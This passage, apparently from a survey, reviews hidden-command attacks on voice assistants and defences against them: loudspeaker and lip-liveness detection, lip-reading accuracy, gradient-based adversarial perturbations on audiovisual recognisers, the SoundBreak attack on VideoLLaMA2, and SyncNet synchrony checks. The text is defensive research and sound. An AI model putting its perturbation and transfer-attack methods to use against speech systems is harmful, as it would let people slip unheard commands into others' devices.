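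Eisenhofer and colleagues report that the defence made the perturbation 24.33 dB louder on average. That figure comes from the 12 dB setting, where only two attacks succeeded, so one side of the comparison is based on just those two. At Φ = 0, the setting that matches human hearing, the increase was about 5 dB.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong. They rated attacks on the filtered recogniser as sounding clearly worse than attacks on the ordinary one. But they heard each sample alongside the clean original and knew they were judging quality, whereas someone with the radio on at home has no clean version to compare and isn't listening for flaws.

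DOMPTEUR does not alert anyone to an attack, so a person has to hear the noise and intervene. The paper also criticises Ma and colleagues' audiovisual detector, which uses the synchrony check, because it was trained on a fixed set of attacks and an informed attacker could evade it. A camera-based defence has to be tested against the same kind of adaptive attack that defeated the temporal dependency defence.

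### Recognising a loudspeaker

An ordinary spoken command played through a loudspeaker should pass all of these tests, because its transcript is stable, the transcript of its opening matches the start of the full transcript, and every word is audible. To stop it, the assistant has to recognise that the sound is coming from a loudspeaker.

A loudspeaker makes sound with a vibrating diaphragm, and this gives the sound a slightly different spectrum from a human voice, especially at very low frequencies. Detectors with one microphone look for this difference, but the room also changes the spectrum. An attacker can get past such detectors by adjusting the recording's spectrum before playing it, according to Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*. Their own system, ArrayID, uses the ring of microphones in a smart speaker. They model the sound reaching microphone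 k as

yₖ = C·e^(−α·dₖ)·s

where s is the sound at its source, dₖ the distance it travels, α the rate at which air absorbs it and C a constant for the surroundings. ArrayID takes the logarithm of the signal at each microphone and calculates the standard deviation across the ring. The constant C is the same for every microphone, so it drops out. What remains depends on the original sound and on how much the distances differ from one another.

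That difference in distances hardly changes when the user walks around. For a ring of microphones with a radius of 5 cm, Meng and colleagues calculate a standard deviation of about 3.5 cm in those distances, whether the user stands one metre away or three. With only two microphones, it would depend on the direction of the voice. They acknowledge that real rooms are more complicated than their geometric model and rely on experiments to support it.

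In those experiments, ArrayID distinguished live speakers from 14 playback devices with 99.84% accuracy. The paper gives the number of voice samples as 32,780 in one place and 38,720 in another. On a dataset recorded by other researchers, its accuracy was 97.78%, compared with 84.37% for the best earlier method. Accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks. If 2.22% of genuine commands were refused, a family giving thirty commands a day would have one refused about every day and a half.

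### Sensing the mouth and the body

A phone can also detect lip movement directly. *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes FaceLip, a sonar system for logging in by face. The phone plays three tones between 18 and 21 kilohertz, too high for most people to hear, and records the echoes. At 20 kilohertz a sound wave is about 17 mm long. Lips that move 1 mm towards the phone shorten the round trip by 2 mm, which shifts the echo's phase by about 42 degrees.

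The phone has to separate this shift from other echoes. Moving hands and bodies usually change the frequency of the echo by 50 to 200 hertz, while lips rarely change it by more than 40, so a filter removes most of the unwanted movement. Echoes from walls and furniture stay constant, so the software removes them by keeping only the parts of the signal that change over time. A neural network then detects whether lips moved, and a second classifier compares the movement with the pattern the user enrolled. The tones differ at every login, so an attacker can't replay an old recording of the echoes.

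In tests with 44 participants, FaceLip was over 95% accurate at an equal error rate of about 5%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts attackers. Zhou and colleagues designed FaceLip for use beyond 18 cm, the shortest distance at which a phone's camera could capture the whole face. That suits a person facing a phone or a door entry panel, a much easier setting than talking to a smart speaker across a kitchen.

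Sonar has a clear advantage over a camera when an attacker projects video of a face onto a dummy head. Zhou and colleagues used a $35 projector to show an animated video of a victim's face on a $9 silicone head. The fake passed 98% of liveness checks that asked for a response such as a smile, and 92% of those that looked for a three-dimensional face. A camera records moving lips on such a head, but the silicone doesn't move, so its sonar echo should not look like speech.

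Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier systems that need the phone within 18 cm of the user. One, from 2017, uses ultrasound to track the mouth as the user speaks a passphrase. The other, VoiceLive, sends out no signal and compares when the voice reaches each of a phone's two microphones. Different speech sounds start at different places in the mouth and throat, whereas a loudspeaker sends them all from the same place. The timing differences are tiny, since sound travels a centimetre in about 29 microseconds. Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers can easily manipulate the fixed signal patterns both systems use.

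Another option, used by VAuth, is a vibration sensor that the user wears. The wearer's voice makes the body vibrate, and the assistant can compare that vibration with the sound at its microphone. In principle, this gives the assistant a second record of the voice that does not depend on light or on where the user is facing. It also includes the vibration of the vocal folds, which a camera can't see. However, people have to carry the equipment, a drawback that Meng and colleagues point out for liveness checks with extra sensors. A guest without the sensor could not use the assistant.

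### The three cases without a camera

Liveness detectors can show that a mouth moved or that no loudspeaker produced the sound, but not that the recogniser's transcript contains the words the person spoke. For example, FaceLip's designers advise users to mouth their passcode silently, so it could confirm that a user's lips are moving while the assistant receives a different command by another route. Unless an experiment is named, the expectations below come from reasoning about how each defence works.

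In Case 1, where no visible person is speaking, liveness detection should do well. A microphone array can reject a command from the television even when the room is dark or the owner is facing away, where a camera would struggle. It would not help against a signal sent through a charging cable, because that signal never passes through the array. Sonar or a worn sensor should still detect that attack, since sonar would find no moving lips and the worn sensor would register no voice. A camera that only checks for a moving mouth therefore has to be judged against ArrayID, which reaches 98% to 99.8% accuracy on replayed speech using microphones that many smart speakers already have.

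In Case 2, however, the user really is speaking when the perturbation changes the words, so a test for a live mouth correctly finds one and lets the attack through. PhantomSound nearly always got past liveness detectors for this reason. A worn sensor would probably do little better, since its record would match most of what the microphone received. WaveGuard and DOMPTEUR are better suited to this case because they force an informed attacker to make more noise, and the user is there to hear it. But the adaptive tests of both used digital files, so they don't show how either would perform against a sound added to live speech in a room. A camera could help most in this case, if it can detect that the lips formed "timer" and not "garage door".

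Case 3 also has a live speaker, and the loudspeaker playing the hidden instruction may be on for an innocent reason. An assistant that refused every request made while music was playing would be little use. If a speech recogniser transcribes the hidden command, comparing transcripts may expose it, as it did with the songs Yang and colleagues tested. With an audio-language model, the defender may have no transcript to compare. The nearest equivalents in the 2026 tests against AudioHijack compared the model's outputs before and after changing the audio. They did far worse than WaveGuard had done on DeepSpeech against attackers who didn't know about WaveGuard.

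## What lips show and how well machines read them

In Case 2, where a perturbation changes the recognised words, a camera can help only if the user's real command and the false one require visibly different mouth movements. A camera records the lips and jaw and, when the mouth is open, the teeth and the tip of the tongue. It does not record the body of the tongue, the soft palate or the vocal folds, and many pairs of speech sounds differ only in what those parts do.

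### Sounds that look the same

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. Phonemes that look alike on the lips form a group called a viseme. For example, a speaker closes the lips to say "p", "b" or "m". The vocal folds vibrate for "b" but not for "p", and for "m" the soft palate also drops so that air escapes through the nose, but neither difference shows on the face. For the same reason, "f" and "v" share a viseme, as do "s" and "z", and "t", "d" and "n".

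Researchers have not agreed on a list of visemes. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses a Microsoft map with 21 visemes plus a class for silence, in which "l" has its own viseme. *LinProVSR* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 48 English phonemes into 18 groups and puts "l" with "d", "t" and "n".

Two words are homophenes if their phonemes belong to the same visemes in the same order. On Microsoft's map, "call Pat" and "call Matt" have the same visemes because they differ only in "p" and "m", which share a viseme. The table compares three pairs of commands, using results deduced from that map rather than measured.

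| User says | Recogniser outputs | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|
| call Pat | call Matt | None: the visemes are the same |
| turn on the light | turn off the light | Small: the lower lip touches the upper teeth for "f" but not for "n" |
| play some music | unlock the door | Large: the lips close for "p" and "m", while nothing in "unlock the door" requires them to close |

Sounds within a viseme may still differ slightly on video. Xue and colleagues tried to use these differences by training a lip reader to tell each true sentence from a lookalike, such as "put oval the paste pen fears" for "but over the past ten years". On LRS2, a collection of BBC television clips, this training lowered the word error rate from 43.0% to 35.4%. Some of the gain may come from learning which word sequences are plausible English, since the lookalike sentences are mostly nonsense.

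### What the hidden articulators carry

Real-time magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can film a slice through the middle of a speaker's head, including the tongue, soft palate and back of the throat. *MRI2Speech* (Shah, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) used such films to compare the lips with the hidden articulators. The researchers retrained AV-HuBERT, a model that had learned from lip videos, to transcribe silent MRI films of ten American English speakers.

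When the model received MRI films of the vocal tract, its word error rate was 25.5% with only the lips, 19.0% with everything except the lips, and 14.4% with the full picture, so the hidden articulators carried more information than the lips. The 25.5% is not an estimate for a household camera, because the films show the lips from the side, at only 68 by 68 pixels for the whole vocal tract, and the speakers read from a fixed set of 460 sentences.

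Even an MRI film leaves out much of what the sound contains. *Structured Phonological Representations for Audio–Articulatory rtMRI Speech Classification* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies features of speech sounds, such as where in the mouth a speaker forms a consonant and whether the vocal folds vibrate. Using only outlines of the tongue, lips, soft palate and throat, it reached an average F1 of 57% on new speech from familiar speakers and 52% on new speakers. The best version that also used the sound averaged 85% across the two tests.

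A household device could not use MRI to check a command, because the speaker has to lie on their back inside a large scanner that is noisy enough to contaminate the recording of their voice. A visual check therefore has to rely on the lips and whatever else shows on the face.

Lip movements that don't match the sound can change what a viewer hears, which is called the McGurk effect. For example, a viewer may hear "vaa" or "gaa" when the sound "baa" is played over video of a mouth saying "vaa". Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, made mismatched videos for 147 common words that they expected to be susceptible. Their 20 participants misheard 10.0% of the words from sound alone and 24.8% with the mismatched video.

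### Inside an audiovisual recogniser

An audiovisual recogniser first has to find the mouth. *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates the face in 25 video frames per second, aligns it with an average face and cuts out a greyscale square of 96 by 96 pixels around the lips. A mouth that is covered or turned away already causes trouble at this step.

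Next, a visual encoder turns the crops into lists of numbers that describe the mouth's shape and movement. Su and colleagues use AV-HuBERT, a model trained to predict hidden stretches of sound and video. In parallel, an audio encoder processes the sound. Su and colleagues use the encoder from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Every 10 milliseconds, Whisper takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands.

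Fusion combines the two streams. The video has fewer time steps than the sound, so the system stretches the visual features to the same rate and uses the sound to adjust them. It then sets how much the video contributes to each piece of the transcript:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aS + b)))

Here g is the strength of the visual contribution, S measures uncertainty about the sound, and a and b are numbers the system learns in training. S is 0 if the recogniser's attention is entirely on one moment of the recording, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of it. If a is 4 and b is −2, for example, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives the video a strength of 0.17, while an uncertainty of 0.9 gives it 0.83. The video therefore counts most when the sound is unclear, but its contribution might remain small if a perturbation yields a confident wrong transcript.

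The decoder generates the transcript piece by piece and keeps several candidate sentences. A language model with 7 billion parameters then scores each candidate on how well it fits a simplified record of the lip movements and how natural its wording is. Removing this scoring stage raised the word error rate from 0.75% to 0.97% on clear speech, and from 1.7% to 5.5% when noise was as loud as the speech. The stage resembles a word check, but it ranks the candidates and always returns one, even if none fits the lips.

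Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition*, combine the streams earlier, by feeding visual features into every layer of an existing speech model. These features have no influence at first, so training begins with an ordinary speech recogniser and gradually brings in the video. The finished system accepts audio, video or both. On LRS3, the standard test set, its word error rate was 0.84% from audio alone, 20.9% from video alone (about 25 times as high) and 0.69% from both.

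### Filling the gaps with language

A lip reader has to choose between homophenes somehow, and it generally picks the likelier text. Prajwal, Afouras and Zisserman (2021), in *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention*, make this explicit. Their system outputs the sentence s with the highest value of

α log p(s | x) + (1 − α) log p_LM(s)

where p(s | x) is the probability their lip reader gives the sentence after processing the video x, p_LM(s) is its probability according to a separate language model, and α sets the balance between them. If the video supports "call Pat" and "call Matt" equally, the first term is the same for both. The system then outputs whichever command the language model rates as more probable, whatever the user said.

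Jain and Harte tested how much current lip-reading models depend on knowledge of language. They used 2,189 silent videos of single words, so the models had no surrounding sentence for context. The best model, a version of Auto-AVSR, got about 35% of the words right, compared with 17% for human viewers. A program that saw no video but was given the first three phonemes of each word got 41%. Those phonemes were always correct, which gave the program an advantage, but its score shows how much of a word can be predicted from statistics.

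The models' errors also correlated more strongly with how rare a word was in the training data (0.35 on average) than with how hard people found it to lip-read (0.22). One model built around a language model transcribed "gondola" as "you are not alone".

A security check needs the video as independent evidence of what the user said, so a lip reader that replaces an unusual contact name with a common word weakens the check. Its output may then conflict with a genuine command.

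### Accuracy on talks and on commands

Most published accuracy figures come from LRS3, which contains more than 400 hours of TED and TEDx talks. Its test set has 1,321 clips totaling less than an hour. The sentences in GRID are closer to what people say to a voice assistant. The dataset has 34 speakers saying six-word commands such as "place green at B 4 now", recorded from the front with clean sound.

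Jain and Harte (*AVSRBench*, September 2026) tested three publicly released recognisers on both collections without retraining them. The table gives their word error rates.

| Recogniser | LRS3: lips | LRS3: sound | LRS3: both | GRID: lips | GRID: sound | GRID: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 19.1% | 1.00% | 0.90% | 66.5% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| AV-HuBERT | 28.7% | 1.95% | 1.47% | 83.8% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
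| Llama-AVSR | 26.2% | 0.74% | 0.79% | 116.4% | 42.3% | 84.1% |

Llama-AVSR's word error rate of 0.79% on LRS3 is close to perfect, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from the sound. The model did slightly better without video, at 0.74%, a difference of about five words in an hour of speech (roughly 9,000 words). Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, found the reverse for the same model, measuring 0.77% with sound and video and 0.81% with sound alone. When the sound is this clear, the model makes too few errors to show whether video helps.

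Lip reading failed on GRID. Llama-AVSR's word error rate exceeds 100% because it added words that nobody said. Another table in *AVSRBench* lists AV-HuBERT at 88.5% instead of 83.8%, but the range across the three models stays the same. Adding video to the audio raised all three error rates, by 41.9 percentage points for Llama-AVSR, 8.9 for Auto-AVSR and 0.6 for AV-HuBERT. Jain and Harte treat the 0.6-point increase as no change.

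None of the models had been trained on GRID's sentence pattern. The commands are also odd as English, so knowledge of ordinary sentences misleads a lip reader. AV-HuBERT, working from the lips alone, transcribed "lay white in c 1 again" as "please wine i'll see what". Jain and Harte argue that the recognisers use visual features regardless of their quality, so a poor reading of the lips degrades a better reading of the sound.

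Some of the errors in transcribing audio are only differences in spelling. AV-HuBERT transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "place blew and be 7 please". Three of the six words count as wrong, a word error rate of 50%, but only "and" sounds different from the original. A defence that checked the transcribed words against lip movements would have to compare pronunciation rather than spelling.

Lip reading can be very accurate when the possible sentences are few and known in advance. Xue and colleagues trained their lip reader on 24,750 GRID recordings and tested it on 8,250 others, where its word error rate was just 0.99%. GRID uses only 51 different words, and the model had learned both the words and the pattern of the commands. However, the test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, so the result does not show that the model would work in a home.

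How clearly a person articulates also matters. *AVSRBench* includes three professional lipspeakers, who are trained to make their speech easy to lip-read. Auto-AVSR's error rate from lips alone was 26% for them and 43% for untrained women saying the same sentences. In another set of recordings, people spoke GRID-style commands while hearing loud noise through headphones, which made them exaggerate their mouth movements. Adding video lowered the model's error rate on these commands from 14.0% to 11.7%. A defence can't assume that people will speak this way to a smart display.

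### Beyond LRS3

GRID differs from LRS3 in many ways at once. In a study published in June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested whether recognisers also fail on speech that closely resembles LRS3. They built five new test sets from a large collection of YouTube videos. For each set, they matched every LRS3 test clip with one picked at random from the five YouTube clips most similar to it in the speaker's age, gender, skin tone, head angle and speaking rate, and in length and background noise. The table gives word error rates; those for the matched clips are averages over the five sets.

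| Recogniser | LRS3: both | Matched clips: both | Matched clips: sound | Matched clips: lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 0.95% | 14.0% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama-AVSR | 0.77% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 81.5% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.86% | 18.6% | 16.6% | – |
| USR | 1.1% | 21.5% | 21.0% | 57.9% |
| AV-HuBERT | 1.5% | 23.5% | 23.6% | 65.1% |

All five models made at least 14 times as many errors on the matched clips as on LRS3. Video made three of them less accurate and left AV-HuBERT almost unchanged. It clearly helped only Auto-AVSR, which may have had an unfair advantage because its training data included clips from the same YouTube videos.

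A speech recogniser produced the reference transcripts for the new test sets, and when Lin and colleagues checked an hour of them by hand, they found an error rate of 2.3%. That is higher than any model's error rate on LRS3, but far too small to explain the drop in accuracy. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the drop to models being tuned too closely to LRS3, although they accept that accents, speaking style and other factors they did not match could contribute.

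Short clips were harder for every model. Whisper-Flamingo's error rate was 22.4% on clips of up to three seconds and 8.3% on clips of three to seven seconds. Many voice commands last less than three seconds, which gives a recogniser little context for resolving an ambiguous lip shape.

 

Training on more realistic speech can make video useful. In *Candor-LR*, Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) prepared more than 700 hours of clips from 1,656 unscripted two-person video calls for training and testing recognisers. Without retraining, existing models had error rates of 70% to 111% on these calls when reading the lips alone, and adding video to the sound lowered their error rates by at most 1.6 percentage points. When Jain and colleagues trained AV-HuBERT on the calls together with LRS2 and LRS3, adding video cut its error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%. A commercial speech recogniser produced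 the reference transcripts, so these rates partly measure agreement with that recogniser.

Even after retraining, AV-HuBERT had an error rate of 69.5% from the lips alone. Video alone is therefore not good enough to produce a transcript, but it can improve one. For example, if the audio is ambiguous between "nine" and "mine", a visible closing of the lips can show that the word is "mine".

Video helps most when noise hides the speech. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports results for Llama-AVSR on LRS3 with added noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the error rate was 6.6% from sound alone and 3.7% with video. When the noise was 10 dB louder than the speech, the rates rose to 75.7% and 23.6%. The noise came from a standard collection of recordings and was not designed to make the recogniser output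 a particular sentence.

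## Whether a recogniser that uses both sound and video resists attack

No published study seems to have measured an attack on an audiovisual speech recogniser that alters only the sound. Video might help against such an attack, because it reduces a recogniser's errors in loud noise, and the recogniser could rely on the lips if the sound is corrupted. The closest evidence comes from models that recognise events such as someone playing a cello, from models that answer questions about videos, and from attacks on speech models in which the attacker also altered the video.

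### Random noise and calculated noise

*AD-AVSR* (2025) reports strong robustness for an audiovisual recogniser after tests with noise ranging from 10 dB quieter than the speech to 5 dB louder, and with noisy or partly covered video. Noise of this kind isn't aimed at the model, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that changing sample i of a recording by a small amount δᵢ raises the recogniser's error by gᵢδᵢ. For n samples, the total effect is

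g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

With random noise, some terms are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. If every gᵢ has the same size g and every sample changes by ε, the total is typically about gε√n. An attacker who knows the gᵢ can choose the direction of each change so that all the terms have the same sign, which gives gεn, or √n times as much. For one second of speech with 16,000 samples, the factor is about 126, so calculated noise could be about 42 dB quieter than random noise and have the same effect. Real recognisers don't respond this evenly, so the figure is only an illustration.

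The values gᵢ together are called the gradient. A model that fuses sound and video has a gradient for the pixels as well as for the sound, and an attacker who controls both inputs can use both gradients. An attacker who controls only the sound can still calculate the sound gradient with the real video in place, and use it to search for a perturbation that outweighs the evidence from the lips. This assumes that the attacker has the video in advance. An attacker targeting live speech would need a perturbation that works however the speaker's lips move.

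### Attacks on one stream and on both

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, tested combining sound and video for event recognition. Their model received six seconds of sound and one video frame from the middle of the clip, and had to name the event. Separate networks turned the sound and the frame each into a list of 512 numbers. The model joined the two lists end to end and chose a category from the result.

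The experiments used two main collections. MIT-MUSIC has solo performances on 11 instruments, with 104 videos for testing. Kinetics-Sounds has 27 human activities, such as chopping wood and tap dancing, with 3,103 test clips. The attacker knew the model's parameters and only had to cause a wrong answer. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every audio sample or video pixel once by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the error. A stronger attack, the momentum-based iterative method (MIM), takes ten steps and uses the direction of earlier steps to steady the later ones. The table gives the share of events the model recognised.

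| Input | MIT-MUSIC: FGSM | MIT-MUSIC: MIM | Kinetics-Sounds: FGSM | Kinetics-Sounds: MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stream attacked | 88.5% | 88.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Sound attacked | 50.0% | 6.7% | 33.4% | 3.9% |
| Video attacked | 25.0% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Both attacked | 15.4% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.3% |

When the MIM attack altered only the sound of the music videos, the fused model recognised 7 of the 104 instruments. A model that received only the untouched frames recognised 85. The fused model also received these frames, but the corrupted sound outweighed them.

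Fusion did help compared with a recogniser that uses only sound, which is the usual alternative for a voice assistant. Under FGSM, Tian and Xu's sound-only model recognised no instruments, while the fused model recognised 52% with its sound attacked. Under MIM the figures were 0% and 20%. These numbers come from their comparison of defences, in which the undefended fused model sometimes did better than in the table above, perhaps because the limits on the perturbation differed. When the attacker altered both streams with FGSM, fusion gave no consistent advantage. The fused model did slightly better than an attacked video-only model on MIT-MUSIC (15% against 12%) and worse on Kinetics-Sounds (8% against 19%).

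Altering the sound can also change how a model uses an unaltered picture. Tian and Xu trained a second model to find the part of the frame showing the source of the sound. The model weights each region by how well its features match the sound's, so a perturbation in the sound shifts the weights. In their examples, a sound-only attack moved the model's attention away from the real source.

### How the streams are combined

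Tian and Xu compared five ways of combining the two lists of numbers. A model can join them end to end or add them. Either method can also include gates, where each stream controls how much of the other gets through. The fifth method, FiLM, uses the sound to rescale and shift the video features. The table shows accuracy on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, where each video accounts for about one percentage point.

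| Fusion method | No attack | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined end to end | 88.5% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Gated, then joined | 89.4% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 13.5% |
| Added | 88.5% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Gated, then added | 89.4% | 33.7% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| FiLM | 83.7% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 3.8% |

The two methods that keep the streams side by side until the final layer did best when the attack targeted the sound or both streams. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams may weaken a model. If the same holds for speech, recognisers that mix visual features into every layer could be easier to attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

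### Tian and Xu's defence

Their defence has two parts. During training, they add the cosine similarity of the sound features fₐ and the video features fᵥ to the quantity the model minimises:

fₐ · fᵥ / (‖fₐ‖ ‖fᵥ‖)

This pushes the two kinds of features apart. Tian and Xu argue that the features for each event then form tighter groups within each stream, so a small perturbation is less likely to move an example into the wrong group. The second part stores features from clean training videos. The model rebuilds a new clip's features as a combination of a few stored ones, which should discard some of the perturbation.

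Under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, the defence raised accuracy from 52% to 73% with the sound attacked, from 45% to 54% with the video attacked and from 15% to 42% with both attacked. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 88% to 90%. The defence improved accuracy under MIM too, but to much lower levels. With both streams attacked, the defended model recognised 18% of the instruments and 10% of the activities in Kinetics-Sounds.

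A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses one of its inputs. One rival defence kept 82% accuracy on MIT-MUSIC when the sound was attacked, but it was relying mainly on the picture. To penalise this, Tian and Xu add accuracy without an attack to the average accuracy under the three kinds of attack. On this measure, their defence gained 20.8 points under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC. Under MIM, it gained 26.6 points on MIT-MUSIC but 15.5 on Kinetics-Sounds, where the rival gained 19.4.

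Current speech recognisers that use both sound and video rely more on the sound, so one could do well against attacks on the video and still fail when someone alters the sound.

### Attacks designed for sound and video together

The attacks in Tian and Xu's tests were originally designed for images. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed two that exploit properties of video with sound. They wanted perturbations that would work on models whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. To test this, they trained eight event recognisers on Kinetics-Sounds, using different combinations of sound network, video network and fusion method. They calculated perturbations on one model and tried them on the others. In a first experiment, FGSM perturbations fooled the model they were calculated on 78.3% of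 the time and the other seven 31.7% of the time.

Their temporal attack exploits the fact that an event, such as a dog barking, looks and sounds similar from one moment to the next. Different models probably rely on the same lasting features, so the attack adds a penalty, L_R, for features that vary over time, which steers the perturbation towards the stable ones. It also masks, blurs or rescales parts of the clip during the calculation so that the perturbation doesn't depend on fine detail.

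The misalignment attack reduces the similarity between the sound features and the video features, a quantity the researchers call L_M. The combined attack searches for changes to both streams that maximise

L_cls − λ₁L_R − λ₂L_M

where L_cls is the classification error, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. The temporal attack beat the strongest existing method by 15.7%, and the combination succeeded 95.2% of the time across all eight models, including the one used for the calculation. When the researchers built perturbations on seven models together and tested them on the eighth, both attacks and their combination succeeded every time.

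VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts sound and video, was also given altered clips and asked what was making the sound. It answered wrongly for 74 of 100 clips made with the combined attack and 41 of 100 made with the best earlier method. For example, it mistook an aeroplane for car racing. The perturbations had been calculated on conventional event recognisers, so the attacker did not need VideoLLaMA2's parameters.

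As a defence, Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples so that it resists attacks at test time. Calculating a new perturbation for every moment of every clip is slow, so they divided each clip into segments. For each segment, they calculated one perturbation from a sample of frames and applied it to the rest. They also varied the difficulty of the training in cycles by changing how many frames they sampled and how much of the fusion layer they switched off.

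On Kinetics-Sounds, methods that used adversarial training withstood the combined attack better than those that did not, by 10.9%. Tian and Xu's defence was in the weaker group. The new training method beat the next best by 2.28% on average. These figures compare defences, so they don't show how often the defended models still failed.

### From events to speech

Both studies tested recognisers of events, not speech. Speech recognisers should have the same basic weakness, since an attacker can calculate gradients through them in the same way, but the size of the effect may differ. In event recognition, video is usually the stronger source. For example, Tian and Xu's video-only model scored 82% on MIT-MUSIC and their sound-only model 60%. Attacks on the video also did more damage than attacks on the sound. In speech recognition, sound is much the stronger source, so attacks on the sound may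 do more damage there. A speech recogniser in a home also can't get close to 82% accuracy from lips alone when the sound is attacked.

Zhang and colleagues' success against unfamiliar models is less likely to carry over to speech recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues found that perturbations optimised for one sound-only recogniser almost never work on another. It is also much easier to make a model choose any wrong activity out of 27 than to make a recogniser produce a particular command.

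The best test of sound-only attacks on a model with intact video comes from question answering. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked VideoLLaMA2 with full knowledge of its parameters. It trained one perturbation to work across many clips, so the attacker didn't need to know each video in advance. The strongest version changed 96% of the model's correct answers on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. The same version changed only 14% on Music-AVQA, probably more because the material was different than because the model resisted the attack. A perturbation trained on Music-AVQA with one of the simpler methods changed 89% of correct answers there.

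Corrupting the sound encoder's output worked far better than trying to draw the model's attention away from the video (89% against 19% on AVQA). The researchers describe some successful attacks as causing little audible distortion, but one of their criteria allows a perturbation as strong as the original sound, which people would presumably hear. The conference version of *SoundBreak* reports that the attacks remained effective with simulated room echoes.

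Active speaker detection, which Google built into its Nest Hub Max, is closer to a voice assistant's problem. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attacked TalkNet, a detector that uses both sound and video. On clips TalkNet had classified correctly, its average precision, a ranking score where 100% is perfect, fell to 99% with the sound attacked, 77% with the video attacked and 65.2% with both attacked. A larger change to the sound might have done much more harm, since changes were limited to 0.0005 for sound and 0.5 for video, on scales that are not comparable. Perturbations calculated on modified copies of TalkNet had almost no effect on the original.

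Ma and colleagues found that combining sound and video does not protect a speech recogniser when the attacker can alter both. Without an attack, their audiovisual model recognised 97.2% of single words from BBC programmes. Its accuracy fell to between 10% and 38% under FGSM, a one-step attack, depending on the limits on the alterations, and to 0.07% or less under an attack with several steps.

They also tried to make a second model output an exact target sentence in the style of GRID's six-word commands. With the tightest limits on changes to the sound and video, the attack worked 2% of the time. Doubling the limit for video raised this to 8%. Doubling the limit for sound raised it to 19%, and quadrupling that limit raised it to 66%. The sound may matter more to an attacker, as the accuracy of lip reading would suggest. But every attack also altered the video, so we can't tell from these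 figures how well unaltered video would have protected the transcript.

### Why fusion is different from checking

A fused recogniser combines sound and video into one answer, which can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a recogniser is choosing between "timer" and "garage". It scores each stream, with positive scores favouring "garage" and negative scores favouring "timer", then adds the two scores. In one recording, the sound and the lips both score +2. In another, a perturbation has pushed the sound to +6, while the lips score −2. Both totals are +4, so the recogniser outputs "garage" with the same confidence each time. Real recognisers combine the streams in more complicated ways, but they are also trained to output the right words, not to detect conflicts.

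A separate check measures the difference between the streams instead of the total. The difference is 0 in the first recording and 8 in the second, so the check can flag the second even though the recogniser's output is the same. It could also raise an alarm when the video outweighs the audio and the transcript is correct, so the household would know that someone had tried to interfere.

There is some evidence that attacks make a clip's sound and video features less alike. Zhang and colleagues compared four existing attacks and found that the ones that transferred best to unfamiliar models also left the features least alike. Their own misalignment attack is designed to increase this mismatch. A detector that measured the mismatch might catch the attacks that work best against recognisers that combine sound and video, although an attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the features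 similar. Tian and Xu's defence might make the mismatch harder to use for detection, because it trains the sound and video features to be dissimilar even for genuine clips. A defender would probably need a separate network to compare the streams.

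## Checking that sound and lips move together

A model's own confidence cannot replace a separate check on its two inputs. Hussain and colleagues found that when the strongest *SoundBreak* attack made a model change its correct answers, the model's average confidence in what it wrote fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. The best-known network for comparing sound with lip movement is SyncNet. Chung and Zisserman built it in *Out of time* for television, where the picture often lags behind the sound.

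### How SyncNet scores a clip

SyncNet works on a fifth of a second at a time, which is five video frames at 25 frames per second. One half of the network receives five greyscale pictures of the mouth, and the other receives the sound from the same moment, as 13 numbers describing its spectrum at each of 20 time steps. Each half turns its input into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. SyncNet then measures the distance d between the two embeddings by squaring the differences between matching numbers, adding them up and taking the square root.

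Chung and Zisserman trained the network on about 600 hours of BBC broadcasts that nobody had labelled. A true pair was five frames with their own sound, and a false pair was the same frames with sound from up to two seconds away in the same clip. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

y·d² + (1 − y)·max(m − d, 0)²

where y is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one, and m is a fixed margin. A true pair adds less to the total the closer its embeddings are, and a false pair adds nothing once its embeddings are at least m apart. Both kinds of pair contain the same person's voice, so the network cannot succeed by matching voices to faces and has to learn how sound and movement line up.

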